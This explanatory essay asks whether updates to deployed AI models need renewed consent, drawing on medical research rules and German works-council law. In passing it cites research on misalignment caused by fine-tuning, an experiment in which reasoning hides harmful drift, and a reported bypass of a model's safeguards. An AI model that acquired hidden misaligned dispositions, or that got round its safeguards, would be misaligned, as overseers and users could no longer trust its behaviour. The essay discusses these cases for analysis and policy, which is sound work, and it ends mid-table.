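# Should updating a deployed AI model require renewed consent from the people it affects?

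## How deployed models change, and what consent to a change could mean

A deployed AI model is one that its maker has released for people to use in an app such as ChatGPT or build into their own software. The company that makes and serves the model, called the provider, usually keeps changing it after release. A change can improve the model's answers, but it can also make the model worse at some task or alter its tone, its politics or what it refuses to do. People who rely on the old behaviour often learn of a change only when they notice it themselves. Medicine, employment law and contract law already have rules for when one side wants to change something others have agreed to. The question for AI is whether an update should require *renewed consent*, meaning fresh agreement from the people it affects, or from their representatives, before it takes effect for them.

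An *update* is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour, which includes many changes besides a new model.

### What can change while the name stays the same

The core of the system is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Providers sometimes retrain them without renaming the product. An October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to the models in ChatGPT, describes new training that helped GPT-5 Instant recognise users in distress. Retraining can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model further on insecure computer code and found that it gave broadly misaligned answers to questions that had nothing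 to do with code.

The provider of an AI app starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on facts, tone and conduct. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, but those updates do not apply to its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A model with the same weights can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API.

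Filters are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted customers. Routing software decides which model answers. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the router usually sends it to an older Claude model instead. OpenAI's router used to send conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, but after the October 2025 update it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant.

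Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages for the model to read before it answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records that in November 2026 the company released healthcare configurations of several existing models, which use a dedicated index of medical sources when they search the web. Retrieval can also change answers without an update, because the web changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), an experiment run in the weeks before the US midterm elections, lists news found through web search, routing changes and model updates as possible reasons why chatbots' judgements drift from day to day. The drift was mostly modest. On presidential actions, judgements by Gemini and the Claude models stayed closer to their own from 25 days earlier than to a rival's on the same day, though Mistral's moved much further after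 a change of system.

The last component is the serving software, which runs the weights on the provider's machines. It encodes images, stores earlier parts of a conversation and sets how long a model reasons before it replies. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in two of its GPT-6 models, and it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. In January it had shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on two settings because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the time on a third setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February.

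Kaplan's experiments suggest that reasoning time affects more than a model's speed. He trained a small open model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave visibly worse answers as the harmful share grew. The result shows that a provider could change how a model treats people by adjusting a setting that most users would never think of as part of the model. Kaplan induced this drift on purpose, so his result doesn't show that any commercial model has such a hidden shift.

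### Snapshots, aliases and three kinds of change

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company re-pointed it in June, August, October and November 2026. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

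Users can't easily tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Google released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026 and eight weeks later began routing every request for it to gemini-3.8-flash.

Outsiders can sometimes see a change in a model's answers when the provider moves its name to a new snapshot. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put the same questions to several models over the campaign and found that GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on 2 October 2024, when the name moved from the May snapshot to the August one. It also found abrupt changes in September for which it had no explanation.

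Software developers can partly protect themselves by *pinning*, which means calling a snapshot instead of an alias so that the weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that the router, the safety filters and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) may still change around a pinned model, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. The differences can be larger. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a pinned model's behaviour on moral questions halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice of any change and could not identify the mechanism.

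That case looks like a *silent update*, which Abraham and Bucknall define as an update that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Under this definition, an undisclosed change to a filter or a router counts even if the weights stay the same. They add that current AI rules apply mainly to the model itself, while many changes happen in the software around it.

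A *behavioural regression* is something a system did acceptably before an update and does worse after it. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

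*Value drift* is a change between versions of a model in what it favours, refuses or endorses, or in how it treats people, whether or not its accuracy changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion that its author collected from two releases of xAI's Grok, in February and July 2026. The later release still accommodated conservative users but no longer accommodated liberal ones. The data do not show why, and nobody can repeat the February test because xAI no longer offers the older release.

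A regression is by definition a loss, but value drift may be deliberate and welcome, as with GPT-5 Instant's training on responding to users in distress. People may also disagree about whether a particular drift is welcome. One update can be both a regression and value drift, like the April 2025 change that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Why providers update, and what waiting would cost

Security is the strongest reason to update a deployed model quickly. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the product somewhat worse for honest users. For the gravest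 future bypasses, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which it could not do if it had to consult people first.

Safety and quality fixes are often urgent too. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Returning users to an earlier version, called a *rollback*, is itself an update. A rule that made every update wait thirty days for consent would have kept the faulty snapshot in service during the wait, unless the rule exempted rollbacks. But it would also have delayed the snapshot's release, giving testers a month to find the fault.

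Companies also change models to cut costs. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, mainly because long delays made the program appear frozen, but also to reduce heavy use of computing. It reversed the change a month later after complaints. Old versions also cost money to run, and Google stopped offering its Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026 to save capacity for existing ones. Delaying a cheaper default or a chattier tone by two weeks harms nobody, so the case against delay is much weaker than it is for fixing a security hole.

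The frequency of updates matters as much as their urgency. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI re-pointed its chat-latest alias every six to nine weeks, and the alias tracks only one of the layers. People who had to approve every change to every AI product they use would soon approve them all without reading them.

### Who is affected

Individual users are the most visible of the affected parties. They chose the product, see its answers, and may notice when it changes, though they can rarely stay on a particular version in a consumer app.

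*Deployers* are organisations that use a model in their own product or workplace. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe how a provider's silent update can break functions, output formats or safety constraints that a deployer's software depends on. They propose that deployers write down how the model is allowed to behave, test for it, and block any version that fails. A deployer can also make a change itself, by editing its own prompt or swapping one model for another, which puts its customers and staff in the position it was in with the provider.

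People who are affected by a model but never use it themselves are the least able to notice an update. An employer may use a model to sort job applications or score employees' phone calls, and a hospital may use one to decide whose scan a doctor reads first. If an update makes a hiring model stricter with one group of applicants, those it turns down see only a rejection. They have no earlier result to compare it with and usually no contract with the model's provider.

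Public authorities sometimes decide in place of the people affected. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the maker carry out listed changes later without seeking new authorisation. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change above a certain size. Neither procedure requires the agreement of patients or applicants. Regression testing, in which a provider or deployer compares the new version with the old, gives them no say either, but anyone asked to consent would need the results to know what they were agreeing to.

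### From no information to individual consent

People's power over an update can range from none, when they aren't even told about it, to a personal veto. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and that it backed down after a backlash that began within hours of the release. Some AI development tasks still trigger a switch to an older model, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* now lists them, and users see a message when it happens. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rates providers on how far they have moved from silence towards telling users about updates.

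*Notice* means telling people about a change without giving them power to stop it. On 29 January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The people who received faulty updates from OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in August 2025 had notice at best. Notice may do little even when people can choose. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it explained the change inside the product and later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on the new default.

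Terms of service typically pair notice with a right to leave. The value of that right depends on the alternatives. A software company that has already tested a second supplier can switch within days, while someone with years of conversations in one app loses much more by leaving.

A right to keep the old version spares people that choice, at least for a time. In May 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users ninety more days with o3, and it may let some developers buy dedicated capacity to run a model past its shutdown date. Users of GPT-4o and of the companion app Replika protested and got older versions back for a while. Neither leaving nor keeping the old version helps a job applicant, who did not choose the software and can hardly ask to be assessed by last month's version while other applicants are assessed by the new one.

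If people have a right to object to a change, whoever makes it must drop it, exempt the objector or give reasons. The Replika and GPT-4o users had no such right when they protested. Fable 5 gives users a small part of this right by letting them turn off the automatic switch to an older model, although the filter still blocks the request.

Consent through representatives gives a group a veto that its members could not exercise individually. In Germany, for example, employees elect *works councils* to represent them in the workplace. Under *co-determination*, an employer may not act on certain matters without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it.

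Individual consent is the strongest power people can have over a change, because each person can refuse for themselves. Medical research uses it when investigators ask participants to agree again after a study has changed. If one person refuses a change to an AI model that millions share, the provider must either keep running the old version for that person or stop serving them.

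## Asking again in medical research: reasons for and against renewed consent

A person who joins a medical study agrees to it as the researchers describe it at the time. Studies can run for years, and the researchers may later discover a side effect, lengthen the treatment or find a new use for stored blood samples. They then have to decide whether the first agreement still covers the study or they must ask again, which is called *re-consent*. Medicine has rules for this decision, and several research teams have counted how people respond.

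### What makes consent valid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to let another do something to them "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. His agreement counts only if he is capable of deciding and four further conditions hold.

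The first is disclosure, which means the doctor or researcher must tell the person the relevant facts. Courts have used three standards for what is relevant: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this particular person would want to know. The choice of standard would matter a great deal for AI updates. If an update made a model's tone cooler, a reasonable person would hardly count that as a risk, but someone who talks to a companion app every night may care about it more than anything else.

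Disclosing information achieves little if people don't understand it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that for consent to be valid, a competent person who agrees voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising. Many trial participants overestimate how much a trial will help them because they don't realise that its purpose is to produce knowledge, and longer consent forms can make comprehension worse. Some philosophers reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. If they are right, a clear update notice that a user ignores could still support valid consent.

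Consent must be voluntary, so it can't be coerced. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Cases without a threat are harder, such as a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study. Bad alternatives alone can't make consent invalid, because then no dying patient could validly consent to an unpleasant treatment. On one view, consent fails only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away. A provider that withdraws the old version of a model and then asks users to accept the new one has removed the option some of them wanted. Whether that is unfair depends partly on what the provider had led them to expect.

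Finally, the person must authorise the act by expressing agreement. They can do this by signing a form, or by holding still when a nurse approaches with a syringe, which by convention signals agreement. Dougherty (2021) notes in *Consent* that philosophers also dispute what determines which actions a given consent permits. For AI, the question is which later versions of a model a user's first agreement covers.

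### When researchers must ask again

The US rules for federally funded research address change in a single provision, 45 CFR 46.116(c)(5). Where appropriate, the consent form must say that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. Institutions must also keep a record of the findings they share with participants (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

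*New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, notes that the rules never mention re-consent. The committee uses the word only for a complete new consent process that replaces the old one. It wants ethics boards to choose the least burdensome method that fits the case, which may be a phone call or a short addendum to the form. Sometimes participants show sufficient consent by continuing to attend appointments after hearing the new information. Some changes, such as raising the age limit for new recruits from 60 to 70, don't require telling current participants anything. International guidelines from 2016, which the committee quotes, are stricter and require researchers to renew consent after any substantive change in a study's conditions or procedures.

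Drug trials follow an international standard for good clinical practice, currently set out in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under this standard, investigators should promptly tell participants about anything that may affect their willingness to continue, and document whether they still want to take part. Investigators must then assess whether re-consent is needed, as it might be when safety concerns emerge. If it is, the revised consent form should clearly mark what is new, and an independent ethics committee should approve it before use.

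Both sets of rules are based on whether a change could affect the participant's willingness to continue, not on how large the change is technically. By that test, a one-line edit to a chatbot's system prompt could matter more than a full retraining.

### How people respond

*Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) describes how a research team sought new consent from people in three finished lung cancer studies in Detroit. Their funder, the US National Institutes of Health, had begun requiring researchers to share genetic data through a central database, and the original consent forms did not cover this sharing. The team wrote to 1,833 people, some of whom had heard nothing from the researchers for up to ten years, and telephoned those who did not reply. It obtained written consent from 42.3%. Only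 5.3% refused, but the team could not locate 37.0%, and another 13.7% agreed by phone but never returned the form. The work cost about $48 per person. In nearly half of the sampled phone logs that recorded a conversation, the participant had forgotten taking part in the original study.

A dementia study that had kept in touch with its participants had much more success with the same request. Of 1,340 people, 86% agreed and 11% declined, according to *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, a review by Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015). Researchers then asked some of those who had agreed about alternatives to renewed consent. Two-thirds found it unacceptable to only be notified, and 40% found an opt-out unacceptable.

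The contrast suggests that reaching people was a bigger obstacle in Detroit than unwillingness. A company with a consumer chatbot can reach its users more easily than the Detroit team could, because it can contact them the next time they log in. But it has no such contact with people whom someone else assesses with its model.

Under *dynamic consent*, participants can see their choices on a website and change them at any time. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a health study of 13,393 adults in a valley in northern Italy. Only 22 participants changed any choice between 2011 and 2018. In a survey, participants valued being able to change their choices. The low number could mean that people were content with their choices or that they never looked at them again.

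A larger Australian project points towards the second explanation. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people who had enrolled for genetic screening. An optional web page let them decide who could reuse their data and for what. Only 23.5% made specific choices, and the rest gave a general permission elsewhere. Of the website users who made no specific choice, 91% had never opened the page. When a different enrolment form showed people the same optional questions as they enrolled, 75 of 86 answered them without help.

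Timing also mattered. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes to their choices, and 43 people made 219 after an email warned that the website would close. News of a large data breach at a telecommunications company had no visible effect. People seem to respond when a request reaches them at a relevant moment, and a permanently available settings page doesn't prompt them in that way.

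People disagree about how often they want to be asked for consent. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, a survey of 1,510 people about data sharing, 41.7% wanted to be asked every time, with a right to refuse, 39% preferred to consent once at the start, and 8.9% wanted only to be notified. Wallace and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients in which 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money and 52% said that a request would make them feel respected and involved, so some held both views.

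These studies mostly concern the reuse of stored data, which rarely changes anything in participants' daily lives. People might read a request more carefully when it concerns a tool they use every day, or click through it faster to get back to work.

### From medical studies to model updates

The argument for renewed consent to model updates is that users agreed to a system with certain properties and then relied on those properties, perhaps by building a work routine around the system or by confiding in it. An update changes the properties and therefore the risks. The first agreement covered only the system as it was originally described, so the provider needs to ask again.

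The closest medical parallel is medical AI that keeps learning after a hospital installs it, which Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) discuss in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. Such a system changes over time (diachronic evolution), and copies at different hospitals become different from one another (synchronic variation). A patient who returns for a second treatment guided by the system may face different risks than on the first visit, because the system may have picked up a new bias or undergone "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly drops. General information about the treatment may therefore not be enough for informed consent, and patients may need to know about the particular version that will guide their treatment.

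Hatherley and Sparrow limit this conclusion to AI that helps deliver treatment, such as robotic surgery. When a system only advises the doctor, they expect updates not to affect consent, because doctors don't normally have to tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation. On that view, a hospital wouldn't need to ask patients before updating a model that sets the order in which doctors read scans. They also doubt that manufacturers can always identify the specific risks of a given version of an opaque, constantly learning system. A company that releases its model in fixed versions is better able to identify those risks because it can test each version before release.

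Providers can challenge the argument's first step by replying that users agreed to a service that changes. Biobanks, which store samples for research, rely on something similar, called *broad consent*: participants agree in advance to future studies that nobody can yet specify. But biobanks also have oversight bodies that decide which new uses are acceptable, and Wallace and colleagues argue that even with this oversight, re-consent must at some point be an option. A provider that gets advance permission for any change, but has no independent body to review the changes, has adopted only the part of broad consent that benefits the provider.

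A deeper objection is that updating a model may not be the kind of act that needs anyone's permission. Informed consent mainly protects a person's body and private sphere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients have no right to decide everything that affects their health. For example, wanting the next available kidney doesn't entitle a patient on an organ waiting list to it. Users seem to have even less of a claim to control software on a company's own servers.

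A better argument for renewed consent is based on what philosophers call non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. A provider has this kind of power if it can change overnight a tool that someone's job or emotional life depends on. But outside supervision could also limit that power. Most people think doctors need consent even when someone monitors them closely, but that intuition is much weaker for software. The case for renewed consent is therefore strongest where a change affects people's health, livelihood or intimate life and no independent body checks the provider.

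Asking again may also have value apart from the risks. In *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, most of the 24 people interviewed wanted to be able to record individual choices from the outset, and participants described re-consent as a way to renew the terms of their cooperation with the researchers. Users who have cooperated with an AI provider for years, by reporting faults or sharing their conversations, could see renewed consent in a similar way.

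### One refusal in a shared system

If everyone affected had to agree before an update, one person could block it for millions. Medical research avoids this problem by letting participants withdraw from a trial at any time without penalty while the trial continues with everyone else. Consent to a model update could work the same way. Those who refused would leave with their data and a refund of any prepaid fees, while the rest moved to the new version.

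Leaving is a poor option for people who depend on the system, so the best solution for them is to keep the old version running. This takes computing power and has other drawbacks. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that when copies of a medical system diverge, some may stop improving and become effectively obsolete, so patients at the hospitals using them receive worse care. Users who stayed on an old model could also be left with an obsolete system, including security flaws that the newer version no longer has. A clinician who encountered several versions would also find it harder to judge how much to trust each one.

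Using one model for all patients isn't neutral either, because it may suit the largest group and serve others badly. An update that improves average performance can therefore still harm a minority. Keeping both versions available for a fixed period is a reasonable compromise, since people can test the new one on their own tasks and the old one can be retired before it falls far behind.

A group can also refuse through representatives, as German employees can through their works councils. Medical research already places a committee between researchers and participants, although the participants don't elect it. The Italian study involved participants more directly. When its researchers planned to invite people back on the basis of their genes, they first studied participants' views on receiving individual results, then rewrote the consent question to offer choices about four types of result.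 Those participants influenced the change before it was final, whereas a consent request usually presents a finished proposal that people can only accept or refuse. For a model that millions share, early involvement may give users more influence than a yes-or-no question on release day.

### Requests that nobody reads

Researchers call the problem of too many requests "consent fatigue". Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that dynamic consent doesn't have to overwhelm anyone if it respects people's preferences about how and how often they hear from the study. But the studies above don't test requests that arrive as often as chatbot updates do.

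A materiality threshold is more practical because it limits requests to changes that matter. *Additional Information Scenarios and Suggested Options*, a table from the US health department, grades new information by its likely effect on participants' willingness to take part. When a study is still recruiting and the news isn't urgent, researchers can tell existing participants about a minor change orally and make a note of it. A significant change calls for an information sheet and a signature, and a major one for a full consent form. François Houyez, in a presentation for the European Medicines Agency, advised limiting re-consent information to one page covering only what has changed.

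The changes that can prompt renewed consent in research translate fairly well to AI. Those listed in SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Subjects* include new risks, smaller expected benefits, heavier burdens and new alternative treatments. A weaker filter on self-harm content would be a new risk, and a drop in accuracy on medical questions would be a smaller benefit. A chattier default tone would be a minor change for most users, though a companion app might need a different threshold for what counts as minor.

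Someone still has to assess each update against the threshold for renewed consent. In research, an ethics committee reviews the researchers' judgement, whereas an AI provider would be assessing its own work. Even an honest provider can misjudge an update, as Anthropic did with its instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short, so the threshold is only as reliable as the provider's testing. Asking for consent wouldn't reveal a fault that nobody had found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can validly agree to a study whose side effects science does not yet know, so users could validly consent to a faulty update and still be harmed by it.

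### Fixes that cannot wait

Waiting for consent can leave people exposed to a known danger. The good clinical practice guideline lets investigators depart from the approved plan when they must eliminate an immediate hazard to participants. They have to inform the trial's sponsor promptly and report both the hazard and the change to the ethics committee.

US law goes further for some emergency research. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for a Multicenter Randomized Trial* describes a trial comparing the drugs ketamine and etomidate in patients who urgently need a breathing tube. Staff ask the patient or a representative for consent when feasible. Otherwise, they enrol the patient and tell the patient or family as soon as possible. The researchers also consult the community and publicise the trial, under plans that an ethics board has approved.

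An AI provider could likewise apply a security patch or a rollback at once, announce it promptly and submit it for review afterwards. The review would still matter because users might reasonably accept, for example, the false alarms from Fable 5's new filter during the emergency but object to them as a permanent feature.

Providers may call every change urgent, or say that asking for renewed consent is impractical. In medical research, *Points of contention* found researchers and ethics committees divided over whether the cost of re-consent is a good enough reason to waive it. Researchers tended to weigh a project's benefit against the cost of asking, while committees considered the public benefit only after establishing that asking was impractical. A provider that decides alone will probably reason as the researchers do, so an emergency exception should require it to show a hazard to people.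 Commercial pressure to release a feature would not qualify.

### People who never agreed in the first place

The argument from reliance doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI, because she never agreed to any version of the system. Her claim has to rest on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin examined this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which is about who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. He found the usual answer circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He concluded that the group must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to giving everyone a vote on everything.

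Read that broadly, the principle covers too many decisions. An employer's new interview questions also affect applicants, but nobody thinks applicants must approve them. A narrower version would count only serious interests, such as those in work, health or liberty, and would apply most strongly when one update changes decisions at many employers on the same day. The principle also requires only that people have a say, which a hearing or a representative can provide without giving each person a veto.

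Finding people is also difficult. Cote and colleagues had names, old addresses and credit records, but still failed to locate over a third of their former participants. They reached 72% of white participants but only 56% of Black participants, and had more trouble finding men and younger people. Among those they reached, willingness to consent did not differ significantly between these groups. A system that relies on individual requests would therefore get answers mostly from the people who are easiest to find. An employer can't even list the people to ask, because it doesn't know who will apply next month.

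Emergency researchers face the same problem. They cannot know who will arrive unconscious, so they consult the community the patients will come from. An employer could consult trade unions and disability organisations before it updates a hiring model, then tell each applicant which version assessed them and how to challenge the result. The consultation would need to be local as well as national. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a bias may be worse in one hospital's copy of a system than in another's, and a national body that looked only at average results could miss it.

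## German works councils and updates to systems that can monitor staff

German employees can agree or refuse as a group through their elected works council, whereas medical researchers usually have to find and ask each participant separately. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. Few existing laws come closer to giving people a joint say over the workplace AI systems that affect them. But the rule dates from 1972, when factory machines stayed much the same for years, and it doesn't mention updates. Employers and works councils therefore have to work out for themselves which changes need a new agreement.

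### What the law covers

Section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act lists matters on which an employer can't act alone, unless a statute or a collective agreement already regulates them. Number 6 on the list is the "introduction and use" of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, noted in 2021 that the Act has no equally explicit rule for other uses of digital technology.

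The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest employment court, reads "designed to monitor" much more broadly than its literal meaning, which would cover a time clock but not a word processor. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues that the digital industry association Bitkom published in February 2026, the court requires only that a device be objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

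The device doesn't have to gather the data itself. In a 2016 case about an employer's social media channels, the court found it enough that people typed information in and the system stored it, according to *IT co-determination updates* (2024), an overview by the law firm GÖRG. The court has treated Excel and Office 365 the same way. The firm concludes that practically any IT system qualifies, because most systems can record who used them and when.

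AI systems meet this test easily. An assistant that saves employees' prompts, for example, records what each person was working on and needed help with. Gehrmann and colleagues expect the right to apply regularly, whether the AI is a separate product or part of other software.

### Reaching agreement, and going ahead without it

The employer must tell the works council about planned AI in good time, including how it works and what effects it will have. The council may bring in an outside expert without proving that it needs one. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what the work covers and how much it costs. If they can't, the council can ask a court to give consent in the employer's place. Successful negotiations usually end in a *works agreement*, a binding written agreement between employer and council.

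If negotiations fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle), which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. Its ruling replaces the missing agreement. The council's veto is weaker than a research participant's, because a participant who refuses stays out of the study, while a council that refuses may have to accept a compromise it opposed. But the employer is not allowed to go ahead in the meantime, which gives the council considerable bargaining power.

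Employers sometimes go ahead without the works council's agreement. The council can then obtain an injunction, even though Section 87 doesn't mention one. *Einstweiliges Verfügungsverfahren* (2023), a court decision about rules for mobile working, compares the relationship between employer and council to a continuing legal obligation, which carries enforceable duties even if no statute states them.

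Individual employees can also benefit from a breach of the works council's rights. In Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg's *7 Sa 441/16* (2017), an employer set up a group calendar in Outlook without involving the works council. The regional court held that the instruction to use the calendar was ineffective and that the employer had to remove a related warning from an employee's file.

The council can demand that the employer end the unlawful situation, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled in *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) that this claim doesn't extend to reversing the consequences. Suppose an update to call-centre software adds a function that scores how quickly each employee resolves a complaint, and the employer switches it on without asking the council. The council can have the scoring stopped, but it can't use this claim to reverse bonuses already paid on the basis of the scores.

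The employer may even be able to use the scores in court. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that breaking monitoring limits agreed with a works council doesn't make the resulting evidence inadmissible, and that the employer and council can't validly agree to exclude it. Gehrmann and colleagues add that a breach of data protection law can make evidence inadmissible. A council that discovers a change late therefore can't undo everything it could have prevented if the employer had asked it first.

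All these remedies bind the employer, not the AI provider. An employer can leave a new feature switched off and may be able to keep using a fixed version of the model for a while. Once the provider retires that version, the employer can comply with a court order only by turning off the function or the whole tool.

### Where the right stops

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that an employer did not need the works council's agreement to let employees use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser with private accounts. The employer had no access to their data, so the tool wasn't capable of monitoring them in the sense of number 6.

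The result depended on who could see the data, so the council would have no say under number 6 however often OpenAI replaced the model behind those private accounts. If the employer moved everyone to company accounts with usage reports for managers, it would need the council's agreement even if the model stayed the same.

Public authorities have staff councils instead of works councils, under separate federal and state laws. Disputes about these laws go to the administrative courts. In two cases in May 2023, the Federal Administrative Court adopted a narrower test than the labour courts use. GÖRG reports that the cases concerned the social media channels of the federal pension insurer and the Facebook page of a university hospital. Visitors to such pages can leave comments about named employees, and the pages store these comments.

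The administrative court required actual "monitoring pressure", meaning it must be sufficiently likely that the system stores so much information about employees' behaviour or performance that they feel threatened with evaluation. Nobody could predict whether, or how often, visitors would comment on individual staff, so the court found no right to co-determination. The Federal Labour Court had reached the opposite result in its comparable 2016 case.

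The two tests would treat many AI updates differently. A new log of who used an assistant, and for how long, could be enough for the labour courts, but a staff council would have to show that the log made monitoring a realistic prospect. Its case would be stronger if an update collected all stored comments about each employee and summarised them for a manager. In 2024 GÖRG said it was unclear whether the labour courts would move towards the narrower test, and advised employers to keep making framework agreements or to anonymise data sufficiently.

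Works councils often ask for rules on where a system stores personal data and when it deletes it, but a regional labour court in Hesse decided in December 2024 that their enforceable right under number 6 does not cover data protection law. If an update moved stored conversations to servers in another country, the employer would have to check whether that was lawful, but on the court's view the council could not veto the move under number 6.

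### When an update needs a new agreement

Some public-sector laws explicitly cover changes to a system. North Rhine-Westphalia's staff representation law gives staff councils a say over the introduction, use, "substantial change" or "substantial extension" of automated processing of employees' personal data. The Works Constitution Act mentions only introduction and use.

For private companies, the capability test still suggests that an update needs the works council's agreement if it adds a new way to monitor staff. A council that agrees to a system agrees to certain possibilities for monitoring, usually with limits on how the employer may use them, and a new possibility goes beyond that agreement. The Nuremberg decision supports this reading, since the step that required the council's involvement was setting up one shared calendar within a larger program. As with re-consent in medical research,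 the technical size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs agreement. A new dashboard might need it when a complete retraining of the model does not.

Employers and works councils are likely to disagree most often about AI added to existing software. The Bitkom guide treats this case differently in two chapters. In the chapter on employment law, it expects the co-determination right to apply regularly when an IT system includes AI components. In a later chapter on monitoring, it takes the company's perspective and argues that the council should negotiate over the platform as a whole, such as Microsoft's office suite. An AI component that merely supplements the platform would then usually need no separate co-determination.

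The later chapter is persuasive if the agreement on the platform already limits what managers may find out through any part of it, but much less so if the agreement dates from when the platform offered only e-mail, calendars and documents. With an assistant that can search all of these, a manager might find out within seconds which employees have been slow to reply this month. The data already existed, but compiling them by hand would have taken days.

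A better model can create the same problem without any new feature. Suppose a provider replaces the model in a system that transcribes and summarizes meetings, and the new model can also rate how much each speaker contributed if a manager asks. The works council could argue that the system can now monitor staff in a new way. The employer could reply that managers could always read the transcripts. The decisions above concern new tools and functions, so they don't settle this dispute. The council's argument seems stronger the more monitoring depends on analyzing records as well as storing them.

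To show that the software has changed, the council needs a record of what it agreed to. A works agreement can give the software's version number and date or, for cloud software, describe its state when it was introduced. An agreement that names only "ChatGPT", or a model alias, gives the council little to compare a later version with.

### What update clauses provide

Many employers and councils don't want to argue about the statute each time, so they write their own rules for updates. The model agreement *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), from the Bavarian metal and electrical employers' associations bayme vbm, has a section on updates. The Bitkom guide is less specific and lists points the two sides could agree on.

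| | bayme vbm | Gehrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The existing agreement covers updates | The two sides agree criteria for changes that involve the council again |
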